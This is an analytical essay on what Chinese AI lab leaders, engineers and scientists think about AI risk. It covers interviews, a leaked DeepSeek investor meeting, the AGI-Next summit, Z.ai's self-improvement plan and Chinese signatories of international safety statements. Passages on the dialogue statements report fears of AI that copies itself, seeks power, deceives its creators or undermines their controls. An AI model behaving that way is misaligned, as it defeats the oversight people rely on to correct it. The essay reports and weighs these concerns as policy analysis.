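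Visitors' impressions depend partly on where they go. One reporter went to an AI conference in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, where some sessions covered recursive self-improvement, and titled the resulting article *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. The experts who speak at conferences may not be the people who train models.

In September two Wall Street Journal reporters, Stu Woo and Raffaele Huang, asked more directly about the danger. Some engineers at China's top labs told them that an existential threat looked distant because the technology was still so new, and that they trailed American labs by months or more. In their article, republished by Mint (2026), the reporters write that the apocalypse felt to these engineers like a "first-world problem". Unlike the students who were puzzled by Lambert's questions, these engineers had considered the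 danger and formed a view of it. Their answers are the best evidence in these reports that Chinese builders believe the risk is small or distant.

However, being behind is a poor reason for thinking so. With a lag of six or seven months, Chinese labs would have models like the American ones of September 2026 by the following spring. The engineers' conclusion follows only if they also think that American models are far from dangerous, or that others will have solved the problem by the time China catches up. Zilan Qian made a more modest point to the reporters, saying that American researchers may see more dangerous things because they work with more advanced systems, and that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating social impact. If she is right about the effect of working with more advanced systems, Chinese builders' views should change as their models improve.

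The article doesn't give the engineers' names or number, so "some" could mean only a few. It also appeared within days of Amodei's essay, just after a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had called American appeals to slow down "fearmongering". An engineer who told a foreign newspaper that the danger was close would have been siding with Amodei against his own government.

### What a guest can learn

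Lingua Sinica notes that the April visitors usually talked to only a few people at each company, so it was unclear whether those few were typical. Some meetings took place in large conference rooms, where the guests felt like foreign dignitaries, and others over pizza, at dinner or in hotel lobbies. At Moonshot, the group crowded into a conference room to question several researchers at once, according to Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*.

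People in these meetings answer in front of their colleagues and sometimes their boss. Interconnected describes the head of one lab declaring his commitment to open-source models, which he said kept his researchers honest, while the researchers looked on without expression. Politeness also affects what people say. One researcher felt obliged to entertain the visitors for two days despite having a fever, and someone who takes hospitality that seriously is unlikely to start an argument with a guest about whether the lab's work is dangerous to the world.

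The British visitor saw how a formal setting can affect an answer. A respected Chinese policy expert told the group that safety researchers were concerned because ordinary individuals, not just companies, could now drive progress in frontier models. Open-weight releases help make this possible. But when the visitor asked directly whether open source was a concern, the expert paused briefly, said no, and gave the official argument that it helps poorer countries develop. The expert was not a builder, but a builder in the same setting would have had the same reasons for caution.

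Hosts also shape what visitors see. *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (South China Morning Post, 2026) describes a reporter's visit with foreign guests to a research institute in Shanghai, where a painted map of AI covered a wall. When the guests asked about the placement of Huawei's chip and AI ethics on the map, a staff member reminded them more than once that it was art, not an official statement.

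The companies had something to gain from the April visit. The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, quoted an unnamed person the group met on the trip, who called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would adopt them. It is unclear how that motive would distort talk about risk. A lab that wanted to impress large American customers might advertise its concern for safety, as Anthropic does. Moonshot's technicians instead called safety research overrated, and Lingua Sinica found the meetings at Moonshot strikingly informal. Neither salesmanship nor caution easily explains the technicians' remark, so they probably believed it.

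Language narrowed the sample. Thirty per cent of the group spoke Mandarin, according to a reply in the Interconnects comments that appears to be Lambert's. Xu found that the researchers could discuss technical topics in English without much struggle, but a technical vocabulary doesn't help much with moral philosophy. Labenz warns that English speakers in China are a social class of their own. This bias may strengthen the general finding that researchers had little to say about catastrophe. White reports that every researcher he spoke with reads X daily, so they had probably seen the American arguments about catastrophe. Colleagues who read only Chinese might have even less to say, unless they follow a debate in Chinese that the visitors never heard.

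Speaking off the record probably made people franker, but it also stops readers from checking what they said. Xu presents his findings as composites and does not attribute them to any lab. Wang writes that some labs were open and others guarded but does not name them, so readers cannot tell whether the quietest researchers worked at the most guarded labs, which would suggest they were holding something back.

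The accounts of the April trip agree, but they are not independent. The visitors sat in the same rooms, sometimes heard the same answers, and influenced each other's writing. Wang thanks someone named Nathan for comments on her draft, the British visitor thanks Wang, and Xu borrows Wang's description of the researchers' "monastic" intensity. The agreement makes it unlikely that Lambert misheard or invented anything, but it doesn't increase the number of researchers anyone met.

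Five reports from the same meeting are weaker evidence than five independent reports, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a visitor has a 90% chance of hearing no worry at a lab where nobody is worried, and a 60% chance at a lab where people are worried but careful with guests. One report of hearing no worry then raises the odds that nobody is worried by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Five independent reports would raise them by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. If all five reports come from the same meeting, they count as one observation and the factor stays at 1.5.

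The interview with H, the July conference and the Wall Street Journal's reporting involved different meetings at different times, so the pattern is unlikely to have come from one itinerary or one set of hosts. But in each case a Chinese speaker was talking to someone who would publish the answer abroad. If researchers are careful with all such people, more visits would not show whether they are being cautious or are unconcerned.

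Evidence that companies produce for other purposes avoids this problem. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) uses recruitment adverts to infer what Chinese labs are doing, since a company has to describe the skills it needs if it wants to hire the right people. Adverts like these could test White's claim that most major labs employ safety researchers, but they could not show whether the people who answer them worry about the models they train.

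## What the heads of Chinese AI companies say they are building, and why

The heads of China's AI companies talk more openly about their goals than the young researchers Lambert met. Several say they are building AGI, and one has set his staff to work on AI that improves itself. Most say much less about what could go wrong.

### Liang Wenfeng's motive

Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, announced in April 2023 that it would start building large AI models. The announcement quoted advice to young film-makers that it attributed to François Truffaut: "Be insanely ambitious, and insanely sincere." An English translator later could not confirm that Truffaut said it.

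Liang gave his first public interview the following month, in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The interviewer asked why an investment fund would build such models, and Liang replied that the models had no direct connection with finance and that he had set up a separate company, DeepSeek, to work on them. He wanted to reach human-level AI and explore the mysteries of AGI, and he thought copying ChatGPT would not be enough. His main reason was curiosity, which he cited again in a July 2024 interview.

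Liang can explain why DeepSeek exists without mentioning danger, unlike Amodei, whose "Race to the Top" account of Anthropic only makes sense if there is a danger to reduce. Danger was never part of Liang's reason for starting DeepSeek, so he may not be avoiding the subject when he leaves it out.

### The leaked investor meeting

On 20 May 2026 Liang met online for four hours with investors in DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. The round raised 50 billion yuan, and Liang put in 40% of it himself, according to The Low Down (2026), which published an English translation of part of a leaked record of the meeting. The Chinese original spread online in late July.

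DeepSeek has not authenticated the record. Bloomberg reporters Fan and Li (2026) could not verify it for their article *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, and the company did not immediately answer their questions. Their sources said that DeepSeek had suspended a second round of fundraising, partly because online reports of the remarks had frustrated Liang. This reaction is more consistent with a real leak than with a forgery, which he could simply have denied, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is accurate. Bloomberg had also reported that Liang promised investors in at least one meeting to pursue AGI and keep publishing his models, so the main theme of the record has some independent support.

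In the record, Liang argues that today's models already do better than people on any problem that is completely described. But nobody can completely describe a workplace. When told to fetch Wang, an employee who has spent two months getting to know the company knows who Wang is and where to find him. An AI model needs someone to explain all this. Liang therefore thinks the next problem to solve is continual learning, which would let a model keep learning on the job as a new employee does. He admits that nobody has yet found a method that works.

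Liang compares progress in AI to a staircase on which each step rests on the ones below. Language models came first, then models that reason at length before answering, then agents that carry out tasks. He expects continual learning next, followed by models that can develop their own successors, and then robots. He told the investors that, until AI has a body, he hopes AGI can produce the next version of the model. DeepSeek already wants each model to be useful to its researchers first and to customers second, because Liang thinks this is the fastest route to AGI.

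This is recursive self-improvement, which the American employees who signed the July letter feared could advance faster than humans could control. Liang expects it to be gradual, with no critical point, but he calls it non-linear because AI would speed up the research that improves AI. He presents it as a way to save effort. He reasons that if models that learn continually can do research, they can solve robotics, and his staff will not have to do that tiring work themselves.

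ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that the dangers of AGI never come up in the meeting. The translation in The Low Down contains only 13 selected questions and answers, so it can't confirm this, but the longer Chinese text supports it. In that text, Liang says the biggest risk to DeepSeek is that its staff might leave. He also discusses hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, but as a product problem and not a priority.

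The investors in the record don't ask about danger either. According to ChinaTalk, they asked most about training on Chinese chips. Few founders would tell potential investors unprompted that their product might be catastrophic, so the record shows much more about how Liang presents his company than about what he believes. ChinaTalk suggests that he may be less worried than American founders, and adds that hoping the race is far from over is convenient for a company that is behind. His staff don't have to share his silence, since Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, has warned publicly about AI's effects on society.

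Liang has opinions about who should benefit from AI. He told the investors that AI might eventually account for a tenth of the economy, and that a company planning to keep a large share of this would lose to one that would settle for less. DeepSeek charges enough for access to its models to recover the cost of the hardware in about ten months, and he believes it could double the price and lose few customers. When the company cut the price of one model to a quarter, he said, many employees cheered in its group chat. Liang calls this restraint a strategy, so generosity is not his only motive, but he has a developed view about the social effects of AI, which Lambert seldom heard from the researchers he met.

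### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Z.ai and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Founders and leading researchers from Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent took part, but DeepSeek did not. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the transcript.

Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai and a professor at Tsinghua, warned against overconfidence. He said the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening", because most American models are closed, although some people thought China's open-weight models had overtaken America's. Epoch AI's measurements show a fairly steady lag, but they cover only released models.

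Tang was much bolder about the long term. He listed three abilities that people have and current models lack or have only in part: combining sight, sound and touch into a single perception; lasting memory with continual learning; and reflection that might one day include self-awareness. He said experts from the labs disagreed about whether a model could become self-aware, but he was inclined to think it possible and worth exploring. He also suggested that AI might eventually be conscious.

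Tang raised giving a machine a sense of itself and its own goals as a research topic, along with better memory. An American worried about AI might see such a machine as the start of the danger. As part of this work, however, Tang would like a model to be able to explain why it produced something and what its goals are, and truthful explanations would make a dangerous model easier to catch.

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, spent most of his talk on how models can learn more from each unit of training text and handle very long documents. He also gave a reason for pursuing AGI, which he took from a conversation with Kimi, his company's model. He said that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress.

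On this argument, there is something to fear from AGI, but stopping its development would be worse. That is a reasonable reply to someone who wants to abandon AGI forever, but a weaker one to Amodei, who wants one or two extra years to make the models safe. A delay of that length would only postpone the benefits, whereas human extinction would end them permanently. The model's output in support of the argument is not further evidence for it, because Moonshot trained the model.

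Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated a 20% chance that a Chinese company will lead the field. He thought America might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said American labs could use a huge amount of their computing power to develop the next generation of models, while Qwen needed most of its own to serve customers. If he is right about the odds, an American lab will probably be the first to face whatever dangers the most capable models bring.

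In the remarks that ChinaTalk highlights, Lin and Yao Shunyu of Tencent wanted Chinese researchers and investors to take more risks. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, complained that people in China prefer safe research problems, such as repeating a kind of training that others have shown to work. Lin recalled that wealthy Americans had backed early electric cars despite leaking roofs and even fatal accidents. Both men were talking mainly about careers and money, but Lin's example involved deaths, and he used it to illustrate a spirit he was glad to see growing in China.

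Lin also spoke about helping people, by which he mostly meant giving them access to AI. His team published one of its early small models so that students who could not afford large experiments could still finish their degrees. The team added Urdu after friends in Pakistan told him they had no large model they could use. He said that anyone who doesn't aim to help all of humanity might do better not to build AI. Like Liang, he was concerned about who might go without AI. He seemed less concerned about what a very capable system might do.

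Zhang Bo, a senior AI scientist at Tsinghua who has written about AI risk, closed the summit. He said people who run companies need not think as far ahead as machine consciousness, but must consider alignment and governance. Tang, a company founder, had discussed consciousness at the same event. Zhang's advice partly fits the idea that Chinese builders leave the larger questions to others, but he still wanted companies to consider alignment, the technical problem at the centre of the American debate.

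### Usefulness before AGI

Other prominent people in Chinese technology are not very interested in AGI. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, reports the views of two. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China concentrates on using AI to solve practical problems of development, whereas Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thinks delivering AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI.

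Ren's company makes the chips that run AI, so it stands to gain if every factory and hospital uses the technology. Gong studies strategy and isn't a builder. Both are talking about priorities, and neither claims AGI would be safe. Still, someone who regards AGI as a distraction will probably also regard the danger of people losing control of it as a distraction. Fraud and unemployment are harder for such a person to dismiss, because wider use of AI, which they want, could make both worse.

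Their position is close to the government's. China's new Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, mentions exploring ways to develop AGI, but its executive summary leaves AGI out, and the government's AI agenda for 2026 emphasises specific targets for putting AI to use. In 2017, when officials used the Chinese term for AGI, outsiders could safely read it as "general-purpose AI". The new plan mentions AGI separately from general-purpose models, which suggests that officials now mean something more ambitious.

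Official priorities also affect how researchers describe their work. Qian finds that state-backed labs present AGI research as part of the government's campaign to apply AI throughout the economy. Academics publish reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing and public data. The head of a Chinese lab who talks only about applications may have no larger goal, or may be describing one in terms that officials will support.

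### An AGI with a body

Qian finds a shared picture of AGI among many Chinese company founders and scientists. In this picture, AI reaches human-level intelligence by acting in the physical world and learning from what happens. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes it as building a brain and then giving it hands and feet. The process has four steps:

1. A model takes in several kinds of input, such as images, sound and language. Yan Junjie, the chief executive of MiniMax, says AGI must be able to do this.
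2. A *world model* predicts what will happen if the system acts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence describes this as a move from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world.
3. A robot carries out the action. AI that senses and acts through a body in this way is called *embodied AI*.
4. The system uses the result to retrain itself, and the process starts again.

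For example, a table-clearing robot's camera might show a wet glass, and its world model might predict that a light grip will lift it. If the glass slips, the system uses the error as training data to adjust its parameters, and the robot grips harder next time.

Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, argues that AI cannot keep improving itself on a fixed set of data, because it contains only what people have already expressed. He says a machine that acts in the world can collect new data and learn things that nobody has written down. Zhu Song-chun, who heads a Beijing institute, extends the idea to values. His institute wants AI to develop a value system by living among people and following their example, which would be a form of alignment if it worked.

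Zhang Bo expects language models to learn first from conversation with people, then from acting as agents in a virtual world, and finally from acting through robots in the physical world. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts embodiment last.

This picture implies slower progress than the American one, because AI can speed up thinking and programming far more than it can speed up physical events. Suppose each new version of a system takes P months of collecting data in the physical world and S months of work that software can do. If AI speeds up the software work by a factor of k, the cycle takes P + S/k months.

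If a cycle took six months of software work and six months of work by robots (invented figures), a tenfold speed-up of the software work would cut the cycle from 12 months to 6.6. Even a hundredfold speed-up would leave it at just over six, because the robots' work would still take six months. If all 12 months were software work, a tenfold speed-up would cut the cycle to 1.2 months and a hundredfold one to less than four days. The faster version could then speed up the next cycle further. Many Americans worry about this runaway acceleration, which the physical part of the cycle limits.

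The limit can change, because more robots can collect more data in the same time and better simulations could replace some physical trials. Local governments in China already pay for training centres where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. But manufacturers have to build each robot, and many Chinese researchers doubt that simulations can match the complexity of the real world.

American company heads give much shorter timelines. In January 2026 Amodei said that within six to 12 months AI could do most or all of what software engineers do. Altman's goal for 2028 is AI that can build its own successor without human help.

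A Chinese builder who expects AGI to need a body can therefore work towards it and sincerely think there is plenty of time to deal with the dangers. This confidence depends on the theory being right, and the theory suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips. Qian points out that the American theory also suits the people who hold it, because they have the chips.

### Self-improvement without a body

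Liang is the clearest exception to this picture among Chinese builders. ChinaTalk reports that he considers world models "irrelevant" to what he calls the main quest for AGI, although in the Chinese text he limits this to the present stage of research. He agrees that robots will come eventually, because people need help with physical tasks more than they need computers. Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen also put robots last, but they treat learning through a body as the final stage on the way to AGI. In Liang's plan, software learns to improve itself without a body and then solves robotics.

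Liang also rejects the claim that existing human knowledge sets a ceiling. When an investor raised this, he mentioned AlphaGo, a program with no body that beat a champion at the board game Go with a move no human had ever seen. However, Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Much of the work AGI would have to do is harder to score, so the example shows that software can surpass human knowledge in some fields, but not that it can in all of them.

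If Liang is right, the need for physical data does not slow the early and most important part of the process. China would then have no more time than America once its labs reached that stage.

MiniMax is a less obvious exception. According to Qian, its Chinese peers tend to see it as a commercial company with no interest in AGI, and Yan's view that AGI needs several kinds of input would fit the embodied picture. Yet MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. This self-reported figure covers only the coding part of research, and people may still decide what is worth testing.

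A state-backed lab, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, went further in September 2025. It announced a system that turns records of its agents' work into new training data, and said the system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement". Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything. Automatic coding saves money whatever a company believes about AGI, so a lab can take the first steps towards self-improving AI without a theory of it and without announcing that it has begun.

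The same habit could mislead anyone who judges Chinese attitudes to risk by company announcements. A company that doesn't think of its coding tools as a step towards AGI has little reason to discuss the dangers of AGI when it describes those tools.

### Z.ai's "Touch High" plan

In July 2026, Tang Jie told Z.ai's employees that the company would spend the next two years concentrating on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to the Wall Street Journal report in Mint. He called the plan the "Touch High Project". Self-improving AI was also the concept that led Jacob Coxon to leave Anthropic, according to the same report.

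Tang also promised "extreme safety governance", including spending billions of dollars to understand how AI systems reach their decisions, which even the people who train them mostly cannot explain. Developers could use this work to check whether a model is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, which matters more when models help to build their successors. Tang evidently thinks self-improving AI needs unusual precautions, and he expects his own company to take them.

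The promise is hard to assess. The report gives no timetable for the spending and doesn't say where the money would come from. Chinese AI companies earn so much less than the leading American ones that billions would be an enormous commitment for Z.ai. It is also easier to promise the money than to spend it, and Tang was speaking to employees, some of whom may care about safety.

Tang's ambition is easier to believe because Z.ai has already acted on it. Anthropic's Mythos, a system that can find security flaws automatically, appeared earlier in 2026 and alarmed officials in Beijing, who pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai said it had done so, seven months after Tang warned that the gap with America might be growing.

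Liang and Tang both want AI that can improve itself, but Liang spoke to investors for four hours without mentioning danger, while Tang promised his staff a vast sum for safety. How ambitious a builder is therefore can't be reliably inferred from how he talks about risk, or the reverse. Some Americans have nevertheless taken a matter-of-fact attitude to risk as a sign of small ambitions, and found it comforting. In December 2025 Dean Ball, who later signed the July letter, said "Thank god" that China did not strike him as AGI-pilled. Qian thinks this comfort is becoming harder to justify.

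## Chinese scientists and engineers who warn about AI

In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, told a congressional hearing he suspected there was "no parallel conversation" in China about the risks of AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes him and reports what three Chinese scientists have said about these risks, starting in 2015.

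Most of that material comes from speeches and articles in Chinese, often for entirely Chinese audiences, so it avoids the main weakness of the lab visits, which was that people were talking to foreigners. The scientists still have to avoid contradicting the Communist Party, and Logogram suspects that some Chinese experts take up AI safety mainly to look far-sighted. A warning is more credible if the speaker has repeated it for years or attached a detailed proposal to it.

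### What the scientists fear and propose

Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain. Machines, he wrote, could work without rest, cooperate in any number and improve themselves. He was hopeful about the result, but admitted that people might meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of AGI, which they traced to models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable "consciousness". Logogram finds the paper muddled, because Huang and his colleagues recommend giving AGI a humanlike consciousness in one passage but treat consciousness as the way it would escape control in another.

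Huang signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. By 2025 he preferred stronger defences to slower progress, saying that when a spear is too sharp, one should build a better shield rather than blunt the spear. The comparison suits attacks by criminals better than loss of control over AI, because a spear has no aims of its own. He has also called for investment in dealing with the risks to match the passion for development, though he doubts it will happen. According to Logogram, his own academy has produced little safety research.

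Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua scientist who closed the AGI-Next summit, thinks people can lose control of weak machines as well as strong ones. Discussing the difficulty of controlling neural networks in 2022, he said researchers had expected trouble only when robots approached human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He doesn't expect engineers to remove the problem completely, because he thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom and so cannot be perfectly obedient. He has since warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops a subjective consciousness, by which he probably means goals and plans of its own. He proposes laws and public pressure to deter deliberate misuse. To prevent accidents, he wants developers to evaluate systems thoroughly as they design them and to prepare remedies. Zhang is also chief scientist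 of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory worries that safety work is falling behind capability work. Under his "AI-45° Law," the two should advance equally, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. The angle depends on the units, and neither quantity has agreed units, so a lab cannot use the law to judge whether it has done enough safety work.

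Zhou and his colleagues also sort safety methods into three layers. In the lowest, developers train a model on examples of good behaviour. In the middle, they can inspect the model and intervene in what it does. In the highest, the model reflects on its own actions and on human values. Logogram objects that some of these methods, such as understanding a model's internal workings, are still research goals. Zhou's lab is among the most active in China on safety and has done much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

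Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, has given one of the bluntest warnings. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes his speech at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that people had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." He thought the destruction could come from the nature of the machines or from people who misuse them.

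Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that doing so might take decades, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On this view, a powerful system could be dangerous simply because it is indifferent to people. Because this argument doesn't depend on machines being hostile, it is less open than calling AI a species to Andreessen's objection that machines have not evolved to fight for survival.

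Zeng wants people to keep meaningful control of AI, but he doubts that control is enough. In the slides for his talk *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, he asks whether human control might itself bring catastrophe. An AI system that does what its owner wants would not protect people from an owner who wants a war. In the same slides, Zeng proposes limits for people as well as for machines.

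### What they have signed

Many of these scientists have also signed joint warnings with Western colleagues. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the search company Baidu who is now at Tsinghua, started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The participants agree on a statement at each meeting.

| Date | Text | Main point | Chinese signatories include |
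|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Pause letter | Stop developing models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi |
| May 2023 | Extinction statement | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| October 2023 | Dialogue near Oxford | Coordinate research and governance worldwide | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| March 2024 | Beijing dialogue | Set red lines for AI development | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Huang Tiejun, Zeng Yi, Zhang Peng (Z.ai), Li Hang (ByteDance) |
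| September 2024 | Venice dialogue | Treat AI safety as a global public good | Yao, Zeng Yi, Tang Jie (Z.ai) |
| July 2025 | Shanghai dialogue | Keep advanced AI aligned and under human control | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhu Yibo (StepFun) |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Ban superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Peng (Z.ai) |
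| April 2026 | London dialogue | Prevent attacks that use AI | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng are among the Chinese signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed. The research group FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists signatories of the first three dialogues. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, a copy of the dialogues' website, lists those for the Shanghai meeting. Zhou Bowen attended that meeting, and his lab helped to host it. He is not on the list, although two of his researchers are.

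The dialogues have become more specific over time. In 2023 the participants wrote that future systems might escape human control and that even aligned ones could destabilise institutions, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. In Beijing they warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to prohibit AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. In Venice, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they added that developers must prove to their own governments that their systems will not cross these red lines.

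By July 2025 the participants thought that some existing systems could already undermine their creators' controls and tended to do so. Gu (2025) described the risk to Chinese readers in *"AI教父"辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report on the news site Huanqiu, explaining that systems more intelligent than people might escape control, with catastrophic results.

The London statement is the closest available guide to Zhang Ya-Qin's current views, since his institute, Tsinghua AIR, published it in both languages as *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The signatories expected people with few resources to gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They thought some damage was already likely and that biological attacks would soon follow. They asked governments to set legal thresholds at which developers would have to test a model and delay its release. They considered delays particularly important for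 open-weight models, and suggested removing dangerous biological knowledge from their training data. Both proposals would restrict most of the leading Chinese labs, which publish their weights.

DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* reported that Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, had signed the October 2025 statement. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, names him among the company executives who signed it in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The institute's company-by-company count, *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), also lists him. The newsletter names Yao among the scientists who signed, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reports that Zhang Ya-Qin signed too.

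Three weeks earlier, Zhang Peng had said that superintelligence was too vague a concept to predict exactly when it would arrive. He thought that by 2030 AI might surpass people only in some respects, according to Reuters' *Partial superintelligence by 2030?* (2025). A ban on AI that surpasses people at almost everything might therefore have little effect on Z.ai for several years.

The red lines are a harder test for his company. Zhang Peng signed them in Beijing, and Tang Jie signed the Venice statement, which refers back to them, though no outside body enforces them. Whether Tang's "Touch High" plan for self-improving AI crosses the red line depends on the word "autonomously". The work could stay within the line if engineers approve each change, but a system that develops its successor without human approval would cross it.

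### Chen Deli's warning about work

DeepSeek seldom appears at public events. Chen Deli, a senior researcher there, spoke for it in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, and DIGITIMES summarised his speech. He divided the coming years into three periods:

1. For three to five years, people and AI will enjoy a "honeymoon" in which working together brings great benefits. Companies should spread the technology and keep it open.
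2. In five to ten years AI will begin to replace some occupations. Companies should warn workers which jobs are likely to disappear, so that they can retrain.
3. In ten to twenty years AI may do most human work, which could make society unstable. Companies should then act as "protectors" of social order and people's welfare.

Chen was describing economic and social disruption, and nothing in DIGITIMES's account suggests he expects AI to kill people or escape human control. He said the measure of success might be whether AI could replace most human work, so the danger he described would come from AI working as its makers intend. Unlike the researchers who were puzzled by Lambert's questions about society, he had thought about the consequences and considered them partly his company's responsibility.

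Chen also thought that slowing down was unlikely, because "everyone is trying to profit from it." Amodei concludes from the same competition that companies and governments must coordinate. Chen instead accepted the race and asked companies to look after the people it harms. He did not explain how they would do so, and a company that replaces most workers would have to give up a lot of its profit to support them.

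### The organisations behind the conversation

Concordia AI, in Beijing, connects Chinese safety researchers with one another and with colleagues abroad. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement, and its employee Kwan Yee Ng helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio led. Concordia AI held a forum on safety and governance at the 2025 World AI Conference, according to its *Special Edition* (2025).

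The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China at international meetings. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins for the Carnegie Endowment from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. In November 2023, Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes at a summit that China attended, and several Chinese experts wanted a similar institute in China. Chinese scientists welcomed the idea on a conference panel in June 2024. The next month, Party leaders set a goal of creating a supervision system for AI safety but did not specify which risks it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the official institute.

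The association that appeared in Paris in February 2025 was a network of existing universities, state-backed labs and research bodies under the industry ministry, so the government didn't have to choose one institution over the others. Yao is one of its leading figures, and Zeng is also involved.

In mid-2025, when the association was four months old, Singer and colleagues found that it had no apparent staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 employees. The association did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and it placed no binding requirements on companies. Its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses them. Singer and colleagues thought that many of the experts involved were sincerely worried about catastrophe, and that the government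 probably supported the association mostly because it wanted to take part in international talks.

Chinese leaders have since spoken more directly about the danger. The July 2026 edition of MIRI's memo quotes President Xi Jinping as telling that year's conference that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI wants an international agreement to stop the race and selects statements that suggest China would cooperate. Still, Chinese scientists can now raise loss of control without departing from official language. Asking China to slow down is more delicate, because the foreign ministry has dismissed American appeals to do so.

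### Who is missing

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang Bo are academics. Huang and Zhou count as builders, but at state-backed labs rather than companies.

Across the first four dialogues, only four signatories worked at Chinese companies that train general-purpose models: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Z.ai, Li Hang of ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo of StepFun, a start-up. All four were founders or heads of research. Counting Chen Deli, who warned about jobs, five company builders have publicly signed or given a warning. Tian Tian of RealAI signed twice, but his company protects other people's models.

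Signing a warning about AI doesn't show how much the risk affects someone's work. In March 2024, the month he signed the red lines, Li Hang joined a panel in Beijing, which Bit Wise (2024) translated for ChinaTalk in *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy, said he had heard that 95% of research spending on nuclear power equipment goes to safety. He asked whether AI should spend 10% or 15% on it, because AI "may also lead to human extinction". When the panel discussed open models, Zhang said they were easier to check for safety. Li said the choice depended on a company's strategy, since the leader will keep its model closed and the company in third or fourth place might open its own to gain an advantage.

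*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented their red lines to officials and chief executives in Beijing, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI.

Most of the American signatories of these texts are also academics. Sam Bowman of Anthropic was the only employee of a leading American AI company to sign any of the first four dialogue statements. This is partly because the dialogues are designed for senior scientists, so an engineer may be absent only because nobody invited her. Anyone could sign the October 2025 statement. The Future of Life Institute counted six signatories from Anthropic, five from Google DeepMind and four from OpenAI, none of them company leaders, and none from xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Zhang Peng signed it, which none of the heads of those companies did.

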